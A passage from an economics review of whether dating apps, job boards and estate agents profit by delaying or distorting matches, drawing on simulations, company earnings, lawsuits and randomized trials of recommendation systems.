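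If the platform shows men 100 cards of popular women, they send 30 messages and get nine matches. With 100 cards of other women, they send 25 messages but get 12.5 matches. A platform that charges for messages therefore earns more by showing the popular women, even though showing the others would produce more matches.

More generally, let *v* be the value of a popular woman relative to another woman, and *s* her acceptance rate relative to theirs. Under the same assumptions, popular women bring in more messages if

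v × s > 1

and more matches if

v × s² > 1

Choosiness reduces matches in two ways, by discouraging men from writing and by leading to more refusals. The two aims conflict when the first condition holds and the second doesn't. In the example, *v* is 2 and *s* is 0.6, so *vs* is 1.2 and *vs*² is 0.72. The acceptance rates on the Korean service also give an *s* of 0.6 for women. Popular men there accepted messages 86% as often as other men. With the same *v*, both conditions would hold for men, so either kind of platform would favour the popular ones.

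Çeldir then predicted how users would respond to one another and simulated 15 months of recommendations under three policies. The results fit this pattern.

| What the platform maximizes | Messages from men | Resulting matches | Popular women's share of cards | Messages from women | Resulting matches | Popular men's share of cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 561,000 | 81,000 | 69% | 100,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
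| Matches | 454,000 | 112,000 | 52% | 98,000 | 45,000 | 66% |
| Neither (random cards) | 243,000 | 36,000 | 45% | 36,000 | 16,000 | 43% |

The published version, *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms*, emphasizes that maximizing revenue and maximizing matches are "not necessarily at odds". That is true when the service shows men to women, where the policy that maximizes revenue and the one that maximizes matches are nearly identical. When it shows women to men, the match-maximizing policy produces 38% more matches from 19% fewer messages than the revenue-maximizing policy. Over both groups, it produces 25% more matches but would reduce the platform's revenue by 3% to 17%, depending on how much of that revenue comes from opening cards and how much from messages.

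Both policies do far better than choosing cards at random, and Çeldir concludes that some bias against unpopular users can help both a platform and its users. But random selection also makes no use of what the platform has learned about who suits whom, so part of the gain must come from better predictions rather than from favouring popular people. The totals also call for some caution, because simulated men opened 42% of cards chosen at random, whereas the real men had opened only 30% of those the service chose for them.

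Congestion and growth also affect the conflict. As congestion increases, both kinds of platform show popular and unpopular people more equally. In a two-period version of the model, couples leave when they match, and a higher match rate attracts newcomers. The more a platform can grow this way, the closer its most profitable recommendations come to those that maximize matches. A platform that can't grow has no such reason to give up revenue now. The American market may have little room to grow. The polling firm SSRS (2026) found that the share of adults who had ever used a dating site or app was 37% in 2024, 39% in 2025 and 37% in 2026.

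All this concerns a service that charges for each card and message. Çeldir's main model covers a single round, so it doesn't show whether a platform that sells subscriptions would gain by making people wait.

### Couples who met online

Dating services produce lasting relationships. In a January 2026 SSRS survey, half of the Americans who had ever used a dating service said they had been in a committed relationship with someone they met there. Global Dating Insights' *YouGov* (2026), a trade-press report on a July 2026 survey, attributes about one in nine relationships in Britain to dating apps, although its headline gives the figure as one in five.

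In the widest comparison, *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,646 people with partners across 50 countries. Sixteen per cent had met their partner online, as had 29% of those whose relationship began in 2023. Among Americans whose relationship began that year, the figure was 50%, but it must be based on very few people, since the survey averaged only about 130 participants per country.

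Among people whose relationships began in 2010 or later, those who met online rated their satisfaction at 4.20 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.28 for those who met offline. Those who met online also reported slightly less intimacy, passion and commitment. The difference in satisfaction is statistically significant but small in practice.

Earlier studies disagree about how couples who meet online fare compared with those who meet offline. Kowal and colleagues review a 2013 study by Cacioppo and colleagues, who surveyed 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. Those who had met online were slightly more satisfied and less likely to have divorced. Rosenfeld, in *Sociological Science*, followed American couples from 2009 to 2015 and found similar breakup rates whether they had met online or offline, though heterosexual couples who met through online dating married sooner.

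Kowal and colleagues suggest that dating has shifted from websites with detailed profiles to apps for quick swiping, which are often used for casual relationships. They can't test this with their data, because they asked only whether people had met online, which includes meeting through social media or any kind of dating service.

The people who meet online may also differ from those who don't. Kowal and colleagues allowed for age, gender, social status and relationship length, but not for personality or how much someone wanted to settle down. They also surveyed only people who were still together. If unhappy couples who met offline split up sooner than those who met online, the remaining offline couples would look happier even if meeting online did no harm.

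### The missing comparison

A platform's revenue motive could raise or lower these figures without anyone being able to tell. In the earlier word-of-mouth example, half of subscribers found a partner when the app worked slowly, and two thirds did when it worked faster. SSRS's figure of one half could come from a service that held people back or from one that did its best, and asking people how happy they are with the partner they found wouldn't show which.

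The useful comparison is between two algorithms serving the same people, one of them run by an operator with no stake in how long they search. Comparing couples who met online with couples who met at work doesn't help much, because workplaces differ from apps in far more than how they earn money. Çeldir's simulation comes closest to the first comparison, but its model learned mostly from pairs that the service's own algorithm had chosen. The records contain no reactions from pairs who never saw each other, so for them the simulation relies on the model's predictions. The predictions were weakest for whether men would accept a message. The model ranked a message that a man accepted above one he refused 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

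Researchers also can't infer the Korean service's goal from the extra exposure it gave popular people, because in the simulation even a platform devoted to matches showed popular men and women more often than random selection would. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would need to know whom the service could have recommended each day, how likely it estimated each pair was to match, and why it chose the two cards it sent.

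## Company records, court cases and users' accounts

A dating company can look up whom it could have recommended on a given day and why it chose someone else. Most of what it publishes is for investors, so outsiders learn who pays and how much, and sometimes what a change to the app cost. Outsiders have learned a little more from lawsuits, although two of the main cases ended in settlements.

### Where the money comes from

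Match Group gets almost all its revenue from users. Its *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y* (2026) gives 2025 revenue as $3,487 million, of which $3,415 million, or 98%, was "direct revenue", meaning subscriptions and one-off purchases. On average, 14.2 million people were paying at any time, at $20.09 a month each. The number of paying users fell by 5% over the year, but the average payment rose by 5%, so revenue was flat.

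Bumble depends just as heavily on paying users. FinancialContent's *Bumble (NASDAQ:BMBL) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations* (2026) reports 3.08 million of them at $22.14 a month, or about $205 million over three months, which is 99% of the quarter's revenue. Gieselmann's argument that advertising can make delay profitable therefore has little bearing on either company, though his argument about capped fees might apply.

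The table combines those figures with results for individual brands from Match Group's *MTCH Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) and later group totals from FinancialContent's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026). Year-on-year changes are in brackets, and the brand figures exclude advertising.

| | Quarter | Revenue | Paying users | Monthly revenue per paying user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
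| Tinder | Q4 2025 | $464m (−3%) | 8.8m (−8%) | $17.63 (+5%) |
| Hinge | Q4 2025 | $186m (+26%) | 1.9m (+17%) | $32.96 (+8%) |
| Match Group's older and smaller brands | Q4 2025 | $145m (−7%) | 2.1m (−14%) | $22.53 (+8%) |
| Match Group in total | Q3 2026 | $891m (−2.5%) | 13.8m (−5%) | $21.19 (+3%) |
| Bumble | Q3 2026 | $207m (−15.9%) | 3.08m (−14%) | $22.14 (−2%) |

None of these numbers reveals how long people search. When a business is neither growing nor shrinking, the number of people paying at any time is

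new payers per month × average months each one pays

Match Group could have 14 million payers because 1.4 million people start paying each month and stay for ten months, or because 2.8 million start and stay for five. Its revenue would be the same in both cases. In the second case, people might be leaving twice as fast because they found partners or because the service drove them away. An outsider would need to know how long subscriptions last and why people cancel to distinguish between these possibilities.

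Hinge, whose slogan is "designed to be deleted", earns nearly twice as much per paying user as Tinder and is growing quickly. This is decent evidence that people will pay more for an app that promises to end their search, but it doesn't show whether Hinge ends searches any sooner.

### What managers are paid for

In its 2025 results, Match Group lists adjusted EBITDA, the related profit margin and free cash flow among the main measures it uses to judge the business, set budgets and pay managers. Adjusted EBITDA measures profit before interest, tax, depreciation and the cost of paying staff in shares.

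The list includes no measure of users' success. But it comes from a passage explaining the company's unofficial financial measures to investors, so a bonus for improving conversations or matches wouldn't necessarily appear there.

A yearly profit target discourages some changes that would pay off later. If a better algorithm loses $10 million in subscriptions this year but brings in $15 million next year through recommendations, only the loss affects this year's bonus. Paying staff partly in shares counters this, because the share price depends on what investors expect over many years. Match Group recorded $258 million in share-based pay in 2025, so its staff had a substantial stake in the longer term. It isn't clear from company-wide totals how the short-term and long-term incentives balance for the people who design the matchmaker.

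### Revenue that Tinder gave up

The company has accepted lower revenue to change Tinder. On the earnings call in February 2026, its finance chief, Steven Bailey, said that tests meant to improve users' experience had reduced Tinder's revenue by $6 million in the last quarter of 2025. That was a little over 1% of Tinder's revenue for the quarter, and less than the $14 million reduction the company had expected.

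It planned to give up more in 2026.

| Period | Expected loss from Tinder's tests |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $6 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $10 million |
| All of 2026 | Three percentage points of Tinder's revenue growth, or nearly $60 million |

The figure for the second quarter comes from Quartr's *Match Group (MTCH) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Quartz (2026) gives $30 million, but $20 million of that comes from disruption at Azar, another of the company's apps. These are forecasts, and the forecast for late 2025 was more than twice the actual loss.

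The tests included new AI recommendation algorithms that changed the order in which women saw profiles. Match Group also expected to lose another percentage point of revenue by extending Face Check, which verifies users by their faces. The company says Face Check has more than halved interactions with "bad actors" where Tinder uses it.

Running these tests counts against the idea that dating companies always put revenue before results. A company that cared only about the current quarter wouldn't have run them, or would have stopped once they cost money. The amounts aren't trivial, since nearly $60 million is more than the extra $50 million that Match Group planned to spend on marketing Tinder in 2026.

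But the comparison with marketing also suggests that the sacrifice may be an investment. Ignoring interest and other costs, a company that loses 3% of revenue for one year recovers the loss if revenue is then 1% higher for three years. A company that cared only about profit could easily accept that trade. Rascoff told investors that the changes involved "near-term revenue trade-offs" and would eventually let Tinder persuade more people to pay, and each of them to pay more.

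He said revenue would recover because more users would have "sparks", or conversations of at least six exchanges, and would then stay longer, stabilizing the number of active users. Tinder therefore expects to profit from better conversations partly because people who have them keep using the app. A change that led couples to leave together would also reduce revenue at first, but without improving retention. It would have to pay for itself through word of mouth or by attracting people who had given up on dating apps. The tests show that Match Group will give up revenue now for revenue later, but they don't show whether its incentive to produce lasting matches is good or bad.

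Match Group expected Tinder's revenue to fall in 2026 by about as much as in 2025, when it fell by 4%. It attributed four percentage points to the tests and Face Check together, which would explain the whole decline. That may be right, but any company with falling revenue has a reason to present the fall to investors as the result of an investment. The figure also depends on the company's own estimate of what Tinder would have earned without the changes, which outsiders can't check.

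### Did the changes help users?

Tinder tried several changes together in Australia under the name Project Aurora. Match Group compares the change in sparks there over the year to December 2024, before the project, with the change over the year to December 2025. It also gives both figures for the whole world but doesn't compare them with Australia's.

| Change over a year | To December 2024 | To December 2025 | Improvement |
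|---|---|---|---|
| Total sparks, Australia | −14% | about −8% | 6 points |
| Total sparks, worldwide | −11% | −5% | 6 points |
| Share of users with a spark, Australia | −2% | +2% | 4 points |
| Share of users with a spark, worldwide | −1% | +4% | 5 points |

Australia did no better than the rest of the world, so its figures look like much weaker evidence for Project Aurora than they do alone. The comparison is rough because Tinder was changing its app elsewhere too, and the project may have helped in ways this comparison can't show.

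The share of users with a spark can also rise without anyone having a better conversation. Suppose 40 out of 100 users have a spark. If five of the other 60 leave the app, the share rises to 40 out of 95, or 42%, a relative increase of 5%. Tinder's monthly users fell by 9% over the year to the last quarter of 2025. If the people who left were mostly the ones nobody was talking to, their leaving could by itself explain the improvement. Tinder could rule this out by following people who joined before the changes, including those who left.

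### The Federal Trade Commission's case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Match Group in September 2019. Its most serious allegation concerned emails to people who had joined Match.com without paying. The emails told them that another user had contacted them, but they had to subscribe to read the message. The FTC alleged that the company sent these emails even when it had already flagged the sender as a likely fraudster, while it held back flagged senders' messages to paying subscribers until it had checked the senders.

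Between June 2016 and May 2018, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an email about a fraudulent message, according to a company analysis cited in the FTC's complaint against Match Group. Some of them would presumably have subscribed anyway, so the emails must have caused fewer sales than that. Match Group rejected the accusation and said that the FTC had misrepresented internal emails and chosen its data selectively.

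If the allegation was true, Match.com was selling access to introductions that it had reason to believe were worthless. The models of delay don't cover this, because the platform gains by making a bad introduction look promising rather than by holding back a good partner. The closest model is Hagiu and Jullien's, in which an intermediary earns money by sending people somewhere they wouldn't have chosen to go.

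No court decided whether the FTC's claims about fraudulent messages were true. In 2022 a federal judge dismissed them because Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, barred them regardless of the evidence.

The FTC's other claims concerned cancellation, people who lost access to their accounts after disputing a charge, and a guarantee. Match Group settled these claims in August 2025 for $14 million, which is about a day and a half of its revenue and which it lists among its charges for the year. The settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true. It is even weaker evidence about the fraudulent messages, because the judge had already removed the claims about them from the case.

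Match.com offered six more months free to subscribers who didn't "meet someone special" in their first six. The FTC alleged that it didn't adequately disclose the conditions, which included contacting five different subscribers a month. In principle, such a guarantee reduces what a platform gains by delaying a match. Suppose a six-month subscription costs $120 and, without a guarantee, everyone still single would pay to renew. Each failed search would then earn the company another $120. If every unsuccessful subscriber got the free months, the company would earn nothing more from them during that time. But if only one in ten met the conditions, a failed search would still earn $108 on average, so the company would keep nearly all of its incentive to delay.

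### Charging people by age

When Tinder introduced a paid version in 2015, it charged Americans aged 30 and over $19.99 a month, and younger people $9.99 or $14.99. A customer, Allan Candelore, sued on behalf of older Californians. Tinder argued that younger people had less money and needed a lower price. A trial judge dismissed the case, but a California appeals court reinstated it in 2018, holding that the pricing Candelore described would be unlawful age discrimination.

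Match Group (2025) announced that it had settled the case, which it described as a challenge to Tinder's "former age-based pricing practices". It took a charge of $61 million for the settlement, more than four times the charge for the FTC case. The appeals court ruled on the law before any trial, so nobody established how many people had overpaid. But whether Tinder had charged age-based prices was never really in dispute, and the company's description acknowledges that it had.

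European authorities objected to a related practice. In March 2024 the European Commission announced that Tinder had agreed to tell customers when it personalized discounts by automated means. Until April 2022, according to the Commission, Tinder had charged by age without clearly informing people.

Charging older people more is different from giving them worse introductions. In Gieselmann's model, charging users different fees can remove the platform's reason to delay a match. A ban on different prices might therefore protect people from overpaying but, in some circumstances, give the platform more reason to prolong their search. This is a weak defence of Tinder's prices, since age is a crude guide to what someone would pay for a partner.

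### The claim of compulsive design

In February 2024, six users filed Oksayan v. Match Group in a federal court in California. They alleged that Tinder, Hinge and The League used game-like features to make people use the apps compulsively, trapping them in a "perpetual pay-to-play loop" despite promises of relationships. The complaint itself isn't evidence that the apps had this effect.

Match Group called the suit ridiculous and said its business model wasn't based on advertising or engagement metrics. It was right about advertising, which brings in at most about 2% of its revenue. Its claim about engagement is harder to reconcile with its later statements. In 2026, under a different chief executive, the headline on its results called the share of users with a spark "a Core Engagement Metric". The company may reasonably see this measure as a sign of success, but engagement is now an explicit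 part of how it expects to earn money.

Even if the plaintiffs were right about everything, that wouldn't show that the apps withheld good matches. An app could encourage compulsive swiping with bright animations and unpredictable rewards while showing everyone the best candidates it could find. An app with a dull design could also rank candidates dishonestly, so neither design nor ranking is strong evidence about the other.

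### An advocate's case against the apps

*Love Behind the Paywall* accuses companies of designing "algorithms to keep users single", hiding better matches from people who don't pay, and charging older users more. Groundwork Collaborative, which campaigns for stronger regulation, released this summary of a paper by Emily DiVito, Yasmine Chokrane and Agatha Pinheiro in 2026.

The evidence for these claims varies, but apps do openly hide some potential matches. They blur the faces of people who have liked a user and charge to reveal them. In the randomized trial that Yoo and colleagues analysed, giving users this information free produced more matches. Hinge places its most sought-after profiles in Standouts, where a user can respond only by sending a Rose, and it sells Roses beyond a small free allowance. As Groundwork argues, the apps restrict these introductions because they can charge for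 them. But the payments also support a free service, and limiting approaches to popular people may reduce congestion, so the paywall alone doesn't show that users would be better off without it.

Keeping users single on purpose is a much stronger charge. Supporting it would require an internal instruction to hold back suitable people, or a test in which the company found a way to produce more lasting matches and rejected it to avoid losing subscriptions. The revenue figures, the paywalls and the claims that Match Group settled contain neither. The absence of such evidence is only weak evidence of innocence, because a company would be unlikely to disclose this practice to investors, and a ranking system could have the same effect without a written instruction.

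DiVito also warns of "slowly degenerating algorithms". If anything, the rise in Tinder's matches that Umoh reports points the other way.

Groundwork is right that Tinder charged older users more, but the settled case and the Commission's announcement concern past practice. Showing that it continues would require comparing the prices people of different ages are offered now. The summary's figure of "as much as $600 per month" is an extreme, about 30 times what Match Group's average payer spent per month in 2025. Even Hinge's average was about $33.

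### What users believe

Many users suspect the conflict of interest that economists have modelled. A study published by the Association for Computing Machinery, based on 7,043 reviews and 30 interviews, describes a "conflict of interest" theory among Tinder users, in which the company's commercial interests work against their own. Reviews come from people with something to complain about or praise, and 30 interviews are too few to show how common a belief is, but both are good ways to learn how people explain what happens to them.

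Users' accounts can't show whether the explanation is correct, because users see only the profiles the app shows them. A user might get 20 likes in the first week and two in the fourth, then pay for a boost and get 15. The app may have held back likes until the user paid. Or it may have given the new profile extra attention at first, shown it to most of the people nearby by the fourth week, and then delivered the extra visibility that the boost promised. The user's experience would be the same in both cases, so even a thousand such accounts couldn't show which one happened.

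Representative surveys include users who don't write reviews. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults in July 2022, 53% of those who had used dating sites or apps described their experience as positive. The figure was 58% among people who had paid and 50% among those who never had. Paying may have helped a little, or people who were already enjoying an app may have been more willing to pay for it.

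Groundwork cites a 2025 survey in which 78% of respondents felt emotionally, mentally or physically exhausted by dating apps. This exhaustion is poor evidence about a company's motives, because rejection, dull conversations and having too few suitable people nearby would be tiring even on a nonprofit app.

These beliefs can still affect how well a matchmaker works. Someone who thinks the app is withholding matches has less reason to answer its questions carefully or take its one daily recommendation seriously. Rascoff told investors he had set out to "rebuild trust" when he took over Match Group in 2025. That will be difficult while users can't tell whether an app is designed to find them a partner.

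## Evidence from job and housing platforms

Most job boards are free for job seekers, so a board loses no subscription when someone finds work and has less reason than a dating app to keep people searching. Employers pay instead, for a post, a click, an application or a hire, and the board earns more by sending people to the employers who pay most. Housing sites usually get their money from sellers, landlords and estate agents. On both kinds of site, people who search for free are therefore more at risk of being steered toward listings that earn the site more than of being kept searching for longer.

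### What employers pay for

Suppose a job board can show Maya one of two jobs. If shown the warehouse job, she has a 10% chance of applying; if shown the office job, 20%. The warehouse would hire 1% of applicants like her, and the office would hire 10%. The warehouse pays the board $12 for each application, and the office pays $4.

The board shows her the warehouse job because that earns it $1.20 on average, compared with 80 cents for showing the office job, even though she is 20 times as likely to end up working at the office. If both employers instead paid $1,000 per hire, the board would earn an average of $1 by showing her the warehouse job and $20 by showing her the office job, so it would show her the office job.

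In *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) describe an experiment in which an online labour market offered some employers a first draft of their job post, written by a language model. These employers were 20% more likely to post the job. Each post attracted 5% more applications but was 18% less likely to lead to a hire. Multiplying these effects gives a rough idea of how the tool would change a platform's income under different fees.

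| What employers pay for | Change in the platform's income |
|---|---|
| Each post | +20% |
| Each application | +26% |
| Each hire | −2% |

Job seekers sent about 28% more applications for every hire. Wiles and Horton found no evidence that the applicants were worse. A more likely reason is that the tool made posting so easy that employers advertised jobs they were less serious about filling. The tool would still have been a success for a platform that charged for posts or applications.

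Charging for hires doesn't fully remove the conflict, because a failed hire creates a new vacancy. Over four years, a job might bring in one hiring fee if it suits the person who takes it, but four if people leave every year. A job board that charges for hires can earn from employers who can't keep their staff, much as Antler and colleagues' dating platform earned from couples who came back.

### Paid places in the ranking

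Job boards such as Indeed and LinkedIn sell promoted listings to employers. A firm may pay for promotion because it has a good job to fill quickly, or because it has to replace most of its staff every year. An applicant can't tell from the promotion which kind of firm is paying.

Applicants could also pay for prominence. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that AI tools have made applying for jobs very easy. People apply for many jobs that don't suit them, and someone who knows they are an excellent fit has little way to stand out. A paid place could help if it is worth buying only for people who fit the job well.

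Suppose a place at the top of the employer's list costs $5 and triples an applicant's chance of being hired, and the job is worth $1,000 more to each applicant than continuing to search. The top place is worth $20 to a well-suited applicant, whose chance rises from 1% to 3%, but only $2 to a poorly suited one, whose chance rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Only the well-suited applicant pays, so the employer can infer from the payment that the applicant is well suited.

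This works less well if some applicants need the job more than others. If the job is worth $5,000 to a poorly suited applicant who has been out of work for a year, the paid place is worth $10 to that person, who buys one too. A well-suited applicant who can't spare $5 for every application drops down the list. The platform collects the fee whether or not the buyer suits the job, so no one can tell from its income whether paid places help employers find the right people.

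### A trial aimed at keeping job seekers

A platform has a reason to keep job seekers even when they don't pay, because employers pay to reach them. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tested a recommendation system designed to keep job seekers on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese service. Ute and Ichimura work for the company that runs it, which earns its money mainly by charging companies for job postings and messages. Recruiters look through a list of candidates recommended for an opening and send messages, called scouts, to the ones they like. A match requires a scout and a reply.

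The existing system ranked candidates by how likely they were to match, which concentrated attention on people who were already doing well. Candidates with very few recent matches were much more likely to stop using the site, while additional matches did little to keep successful candidates on it.

The new system raised the scores of candidates who had recently received fewer than three scouts, if their original score was above a minimum. The increase shrank each time a candidate appeared near the top of a recruiter's list. For example, if it started at 0.2 and shrank by 10% with each appearance, a candidate who had appeared ten times would gain only 0.07. CoupLink's limit on expected matches spread attention in a similar way, although its purpose was to produce more useful matches.

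Wantedly randomly assigned about 3,000 recruiters to each system for four weeks from 10 November 2025. Ute and colleagues counted a candidate shown to either group as having left if they never logged in during the trial. Candidates' odds of leaving were 4.3% lower under the new system, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 1%. Total matches were 5.4% higher, which could also have been chance, and companies were no more likely to leave.

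The trial may have missed a real effect. It randomized recruiters, so the same candidate could appear on lists from both systems, and about 70% of the candidates in each group did. If the new system brought someone back to the site, that person would usually count toward retention in both groups.

Ute and colleagues report no results for applications or hires, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone found work sooner. Staying, as they measure it, is also an imperfect measure of success. This matters little over four weeks, because a candidate who replied to a scout must have logged in and so counted as staying, but over six months, someone who took a job in the first month and never came back would count as a loss. A system trained to prevent such losses could learn to favour candidates likely to keep looking.

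In this case, though, the platform's commercial aim also seems to serve neglected candidates. Someone who has received no scouts benefits from being seen, whatever the platform's reason for showing them. Candidates with higher scores lose some exposure, and recruiters may also be worse off because they see people slightly less likely to reply.

### Recommendations to employers

*The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (Horton, 2017) measured hires directly. In its experiment, oDesk, an online labour market, recommended candidates by name to some employers. Those who received recommendations for technical vacancies filled 20% more of them than similar employers who received none. For example, if 30 out of 100 vacancies would otherwise have been filled, the recommendations would have raised the number to 36.

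Horton found no evidence that the recommended candidates took jobs from others. This may be partly because the system looked for people who were available as well as suitable, which avoids sending every employer to the same busy person. According to the paper's abstract, the recommendations helped most with openings likely to attract few applicants.

Online labour markets typically take a share of what the worker earns, so their incentives are almost the reverse of those of a dating platform that sells subscriptions. If the platform takes 10% of a wage of $20 an hour, it earns $2 for every hour the match lasts and nothing while the two sides are searching. It therefore gains from making matches quickly and from making matches that last. A dating platform can't easily charge this way, and even a labour market loses its fee if the employer and worker agree to continue elsewhere.

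### Trials run with public employment services

Public employment services run job boards without charging anyone, so they come closest to a matchmaker with no financial interest in whom it introduces. They can also link what people do on the site to official records of who found work, which the dating trials couldn't do.

In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) worked with the Swedish public employment service to test a recommendation system on Platsbanken, the country's largest online job board. The system recommends vacancies viewed by people with similar click histories. From April 2021 to March 2022, the researchers randomly varied which of 1.9 million users saw recommendations and which of 605,000 vacancies the system could recommend. Clicks on the recommended vacancies rose by 44%. Clicks on other vacancies fell by only 1%, but there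 were far more of these to choose from, so total clicks rose by just 0.4%.

People who saw recommendations were 0.65% more likely to be employed in the next six months. If 60% would otherwise have had a job, that raises the figure to about 60.4%. The gain per person is small, but the service can provide it to everyone at very little cost.

Le Barbanchon and colleagues randomized vacancies as well as people so that they could look for congestion. They estimate that recommending a job to someone raised that person's chance of working there by about 2%, excluding people who merely moved from one vacancy to another.

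| What changed | Effect on employment in recommended jobs |
|---|---|
| People applied for more of the recommended jobs | +3.1% |
| The extra applications were less likely to succeed | −1 point |
| Applicants faced more competition for the same jobs | −0.05 points |

Congestion, where the system sends too many people to the same jobs, did little harm. The extra applications failed more often mainly because the jobs were harder for those applicants to get. Recommendations had larger effects when they were for less popular vacancies, or for jobs further from home or outside the person's usual occupation.

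Firms with more recommended vacancies didn't hire significantly more people, even though each additional hire should appear in some firm's records. The gain may have been too small to detect there. Or people who saw recommendations may have taken jobs that others would have got, though a comparison with local markets that the researchers left out of the trial showed no sign of large losses of this kind. The exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. The 2023 draft reports that recommending a vacancy raised the chance of working there by 10%, including people who moved between vacancies, but an abstract for a talk by Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot gives 5%.

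The French service tried to avoid congestion from the start. Its website La Bonne Boîte points people to firms that are likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised a vacancy. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) emailed about 500,000 job seekers recommendations of firms, chosen to maximize total expected employment, and compared these job seekers with 300,000 who received no emails. The system accounted for how many people each firm was likely to hire, how hard it is to change occupation, and how much each additional applicant reduces everyone else's chances.

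The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%. Recommending a firm made a person 18% more likely to work there, but that likelihood was very low to begin with. Only about 7% of people applied to a firm the service had recommended, about one percentage point more than would have applied without the recommendation, and one in 143 of the extra applications succeeded. At these rates, it took roughly 14,300 recommendations to produce one additional hire.

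The choice of firm still mattered, since an application to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one to an average firm on the site. Success rates also seemed to fall as a firm received more applications, but Behaghel and colleagues had too few applicants to measure this precisely. They cite a study by Altmann and colleagues that found considerable losses to other job seekers when most people in a local market received similar advice. Small trials can miss this problem because hardly anyone else is following the same recommendations.

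Advice that doesn't name specific vacancies or firms may have less effect. *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, by Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, studied 212,277 French job seekers, some of whom were encouraged to use a site that gave search tips and suggested new occupations and places to look. The site changed how people searched a little, but according to Behaghel and colleagues it had no effect on employment.

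These modest gains suggest that distorted recommendations can do only limited harm to people who are free to search the whole board. If good recommendations raise employment by less than 1%, replacing them with useless ones would lower it by no more than that. The daters in Hitsch and colleagues' study did about as well by browsing as they would have with a central matchmaker, probably because they could also search freely. The limit no longer applies if an AI matchmaker replaces the search box, or if a board ranks good jobs so low that people never reach them.

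### Whether applications are a good thing to maximize

A public service has no reason to steer people for money, but it can still maximize the wrong thing. The French emails were meant to produce as many jobs as possible, regardless of how much people wanted them. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, set out what a service should maximize if it cares about the job seeker. Leaving aside random differences in taste and the pain of rejection, the expected benefit of an application is

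chance of being hired × gain from the job − cost of applying

where the gain is how much better the job is than continuing to search. Suppose each application costs $50 worth of effort and three jobs are available.

| | Gain if hired | Chance of being hired | Gain less the cost of applying, per hire | Expected benefit of one application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | $10,000 | 2% | $7,500 | $150 |
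| Job B | $4,000 | 10% | $3,500 | $350 |
| Job C | $500 | 50% | $400 | $200 |

Ranking jobs by how much people would like them puts job A first, while ranking them by the chance of success puts job C first. Job B is the best recommendation because it combines a reasonable gain with a reasonable chance of success.

Ranking jobs by how likely people are to apply also puts the wrong job first. Someone would have to apply for 50 jobs like A, at a total cost of $2,500, to expect one offer, which would still leave a gain of $7,500. That gain is the largest of the three, so in the model people are most likely to apply for A. But an application shows only that a person thinks a job is worth trying for, and each application for A is worth less than one for B.

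Bied and colleagues ran two randomized trials with the French job service. In the first, job seekers responded better to recommendations based on both their preferences and their chances of being hired than to recommendations based on only one of these. In the second, a system based on predicted applications easily beat the service's earlier systems, and one designed to approximate the expected benefit did slightly better than that. The trials didn't measure long-run employment. The comparison of benefits relies on a model of why people apply, but the trial data supported the model's main predictions.

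This is mildly reassuring about commercial boards. Job seekers would lose little if a board simply maximized applications. The danger is greater when a board weights each application by what the employer pays, as it did when it showed Maya the warehouse job.

### Why a success fee rewards haste

Estate agents usually earn a percentage of the sale price, and only if the home sells. This seems to align their interests with the seller's only partly, since both gain from a higher price but the agent gains much less.

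Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, describe how American agents typically divided the money. The seller paid 5% of the price in the Boston area. The seller's agency passed half of this to the agency that found the buyer, and an individual agent kept about 60% of what their agency received. The seller's agent therefore ended up with

5% × ½ × 60% = 1.5% of the price

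Real estate agents don't face a conflict of interest when they sell their own homes. In *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than their clients' homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after adjusting for recorded differences.

On a $400,000 home, an extra 3.7% is $14,800. The client would keep $14,060 after paying the commission, or about $1,480 for each extra day of waiting. The agent would receive $222, or about $23 a day, and would have to keep advertising the home, answering calls and showing people round. The wait is worthwhile for almost any client but probably not for the agent, who does better by persuading the client to accept an earlier offer and moving on to the next sale.

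The gap could also arise because agents own better homes than the records show, or are more patient than other sellers. But it was larger where agents knew more than their clients, which fits the explanation that agents talk clients into selling too soon. A client who knew that a better offer was likely would be harder to persuade.

The same arithmetic applies to any matchmaker paid on success. A recruiter who charges an employer 20% of the first year's salary earns $12,000 by placing someone at $60,000. Holding out another month for a $65,000 salary would earn the recruiter only $1,000 more and risk the whole fee, since the employer might hire someone else. A dating service with a fixed success fee would gain nothing from finding a better partner. It would want its customers to settle down with the first person they would commit to, which is the opposite of what a subscription service would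 want.

### Steering away from low commissions

Sellers also decided how much to offer the buyer's agent. The shared listings database showed this offer to buyers' agents but not to buyers. Barwick and colleagues studied 653,475 homes listed in eastern Massachusetts between 1998 and 2011. Sellers offered 2% or 2.5% on nine in ten of them.

On a $500,000 home, a seller who offers 2% instead of 2.5% saves $2,500, and the buyer's agent personally receives $1,500 less. An agent with two equally suitable homes to show has a clear reason to show the one offering 2.5% first. This is an example of the diverted search in Hagiu and Jullien's model.

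Homes whose sellers offered the buyer's agent a commission below 2.5% were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer when they did, although the price hardly changed. Barwick and colleagues took care to rule out other explanations.

- The seller's agent might work less hard for a low commission. They compared homes listed by the same agent in the same year, for about the same payment to that agent but different offers to the buyer's agent. The low offers still did worse.
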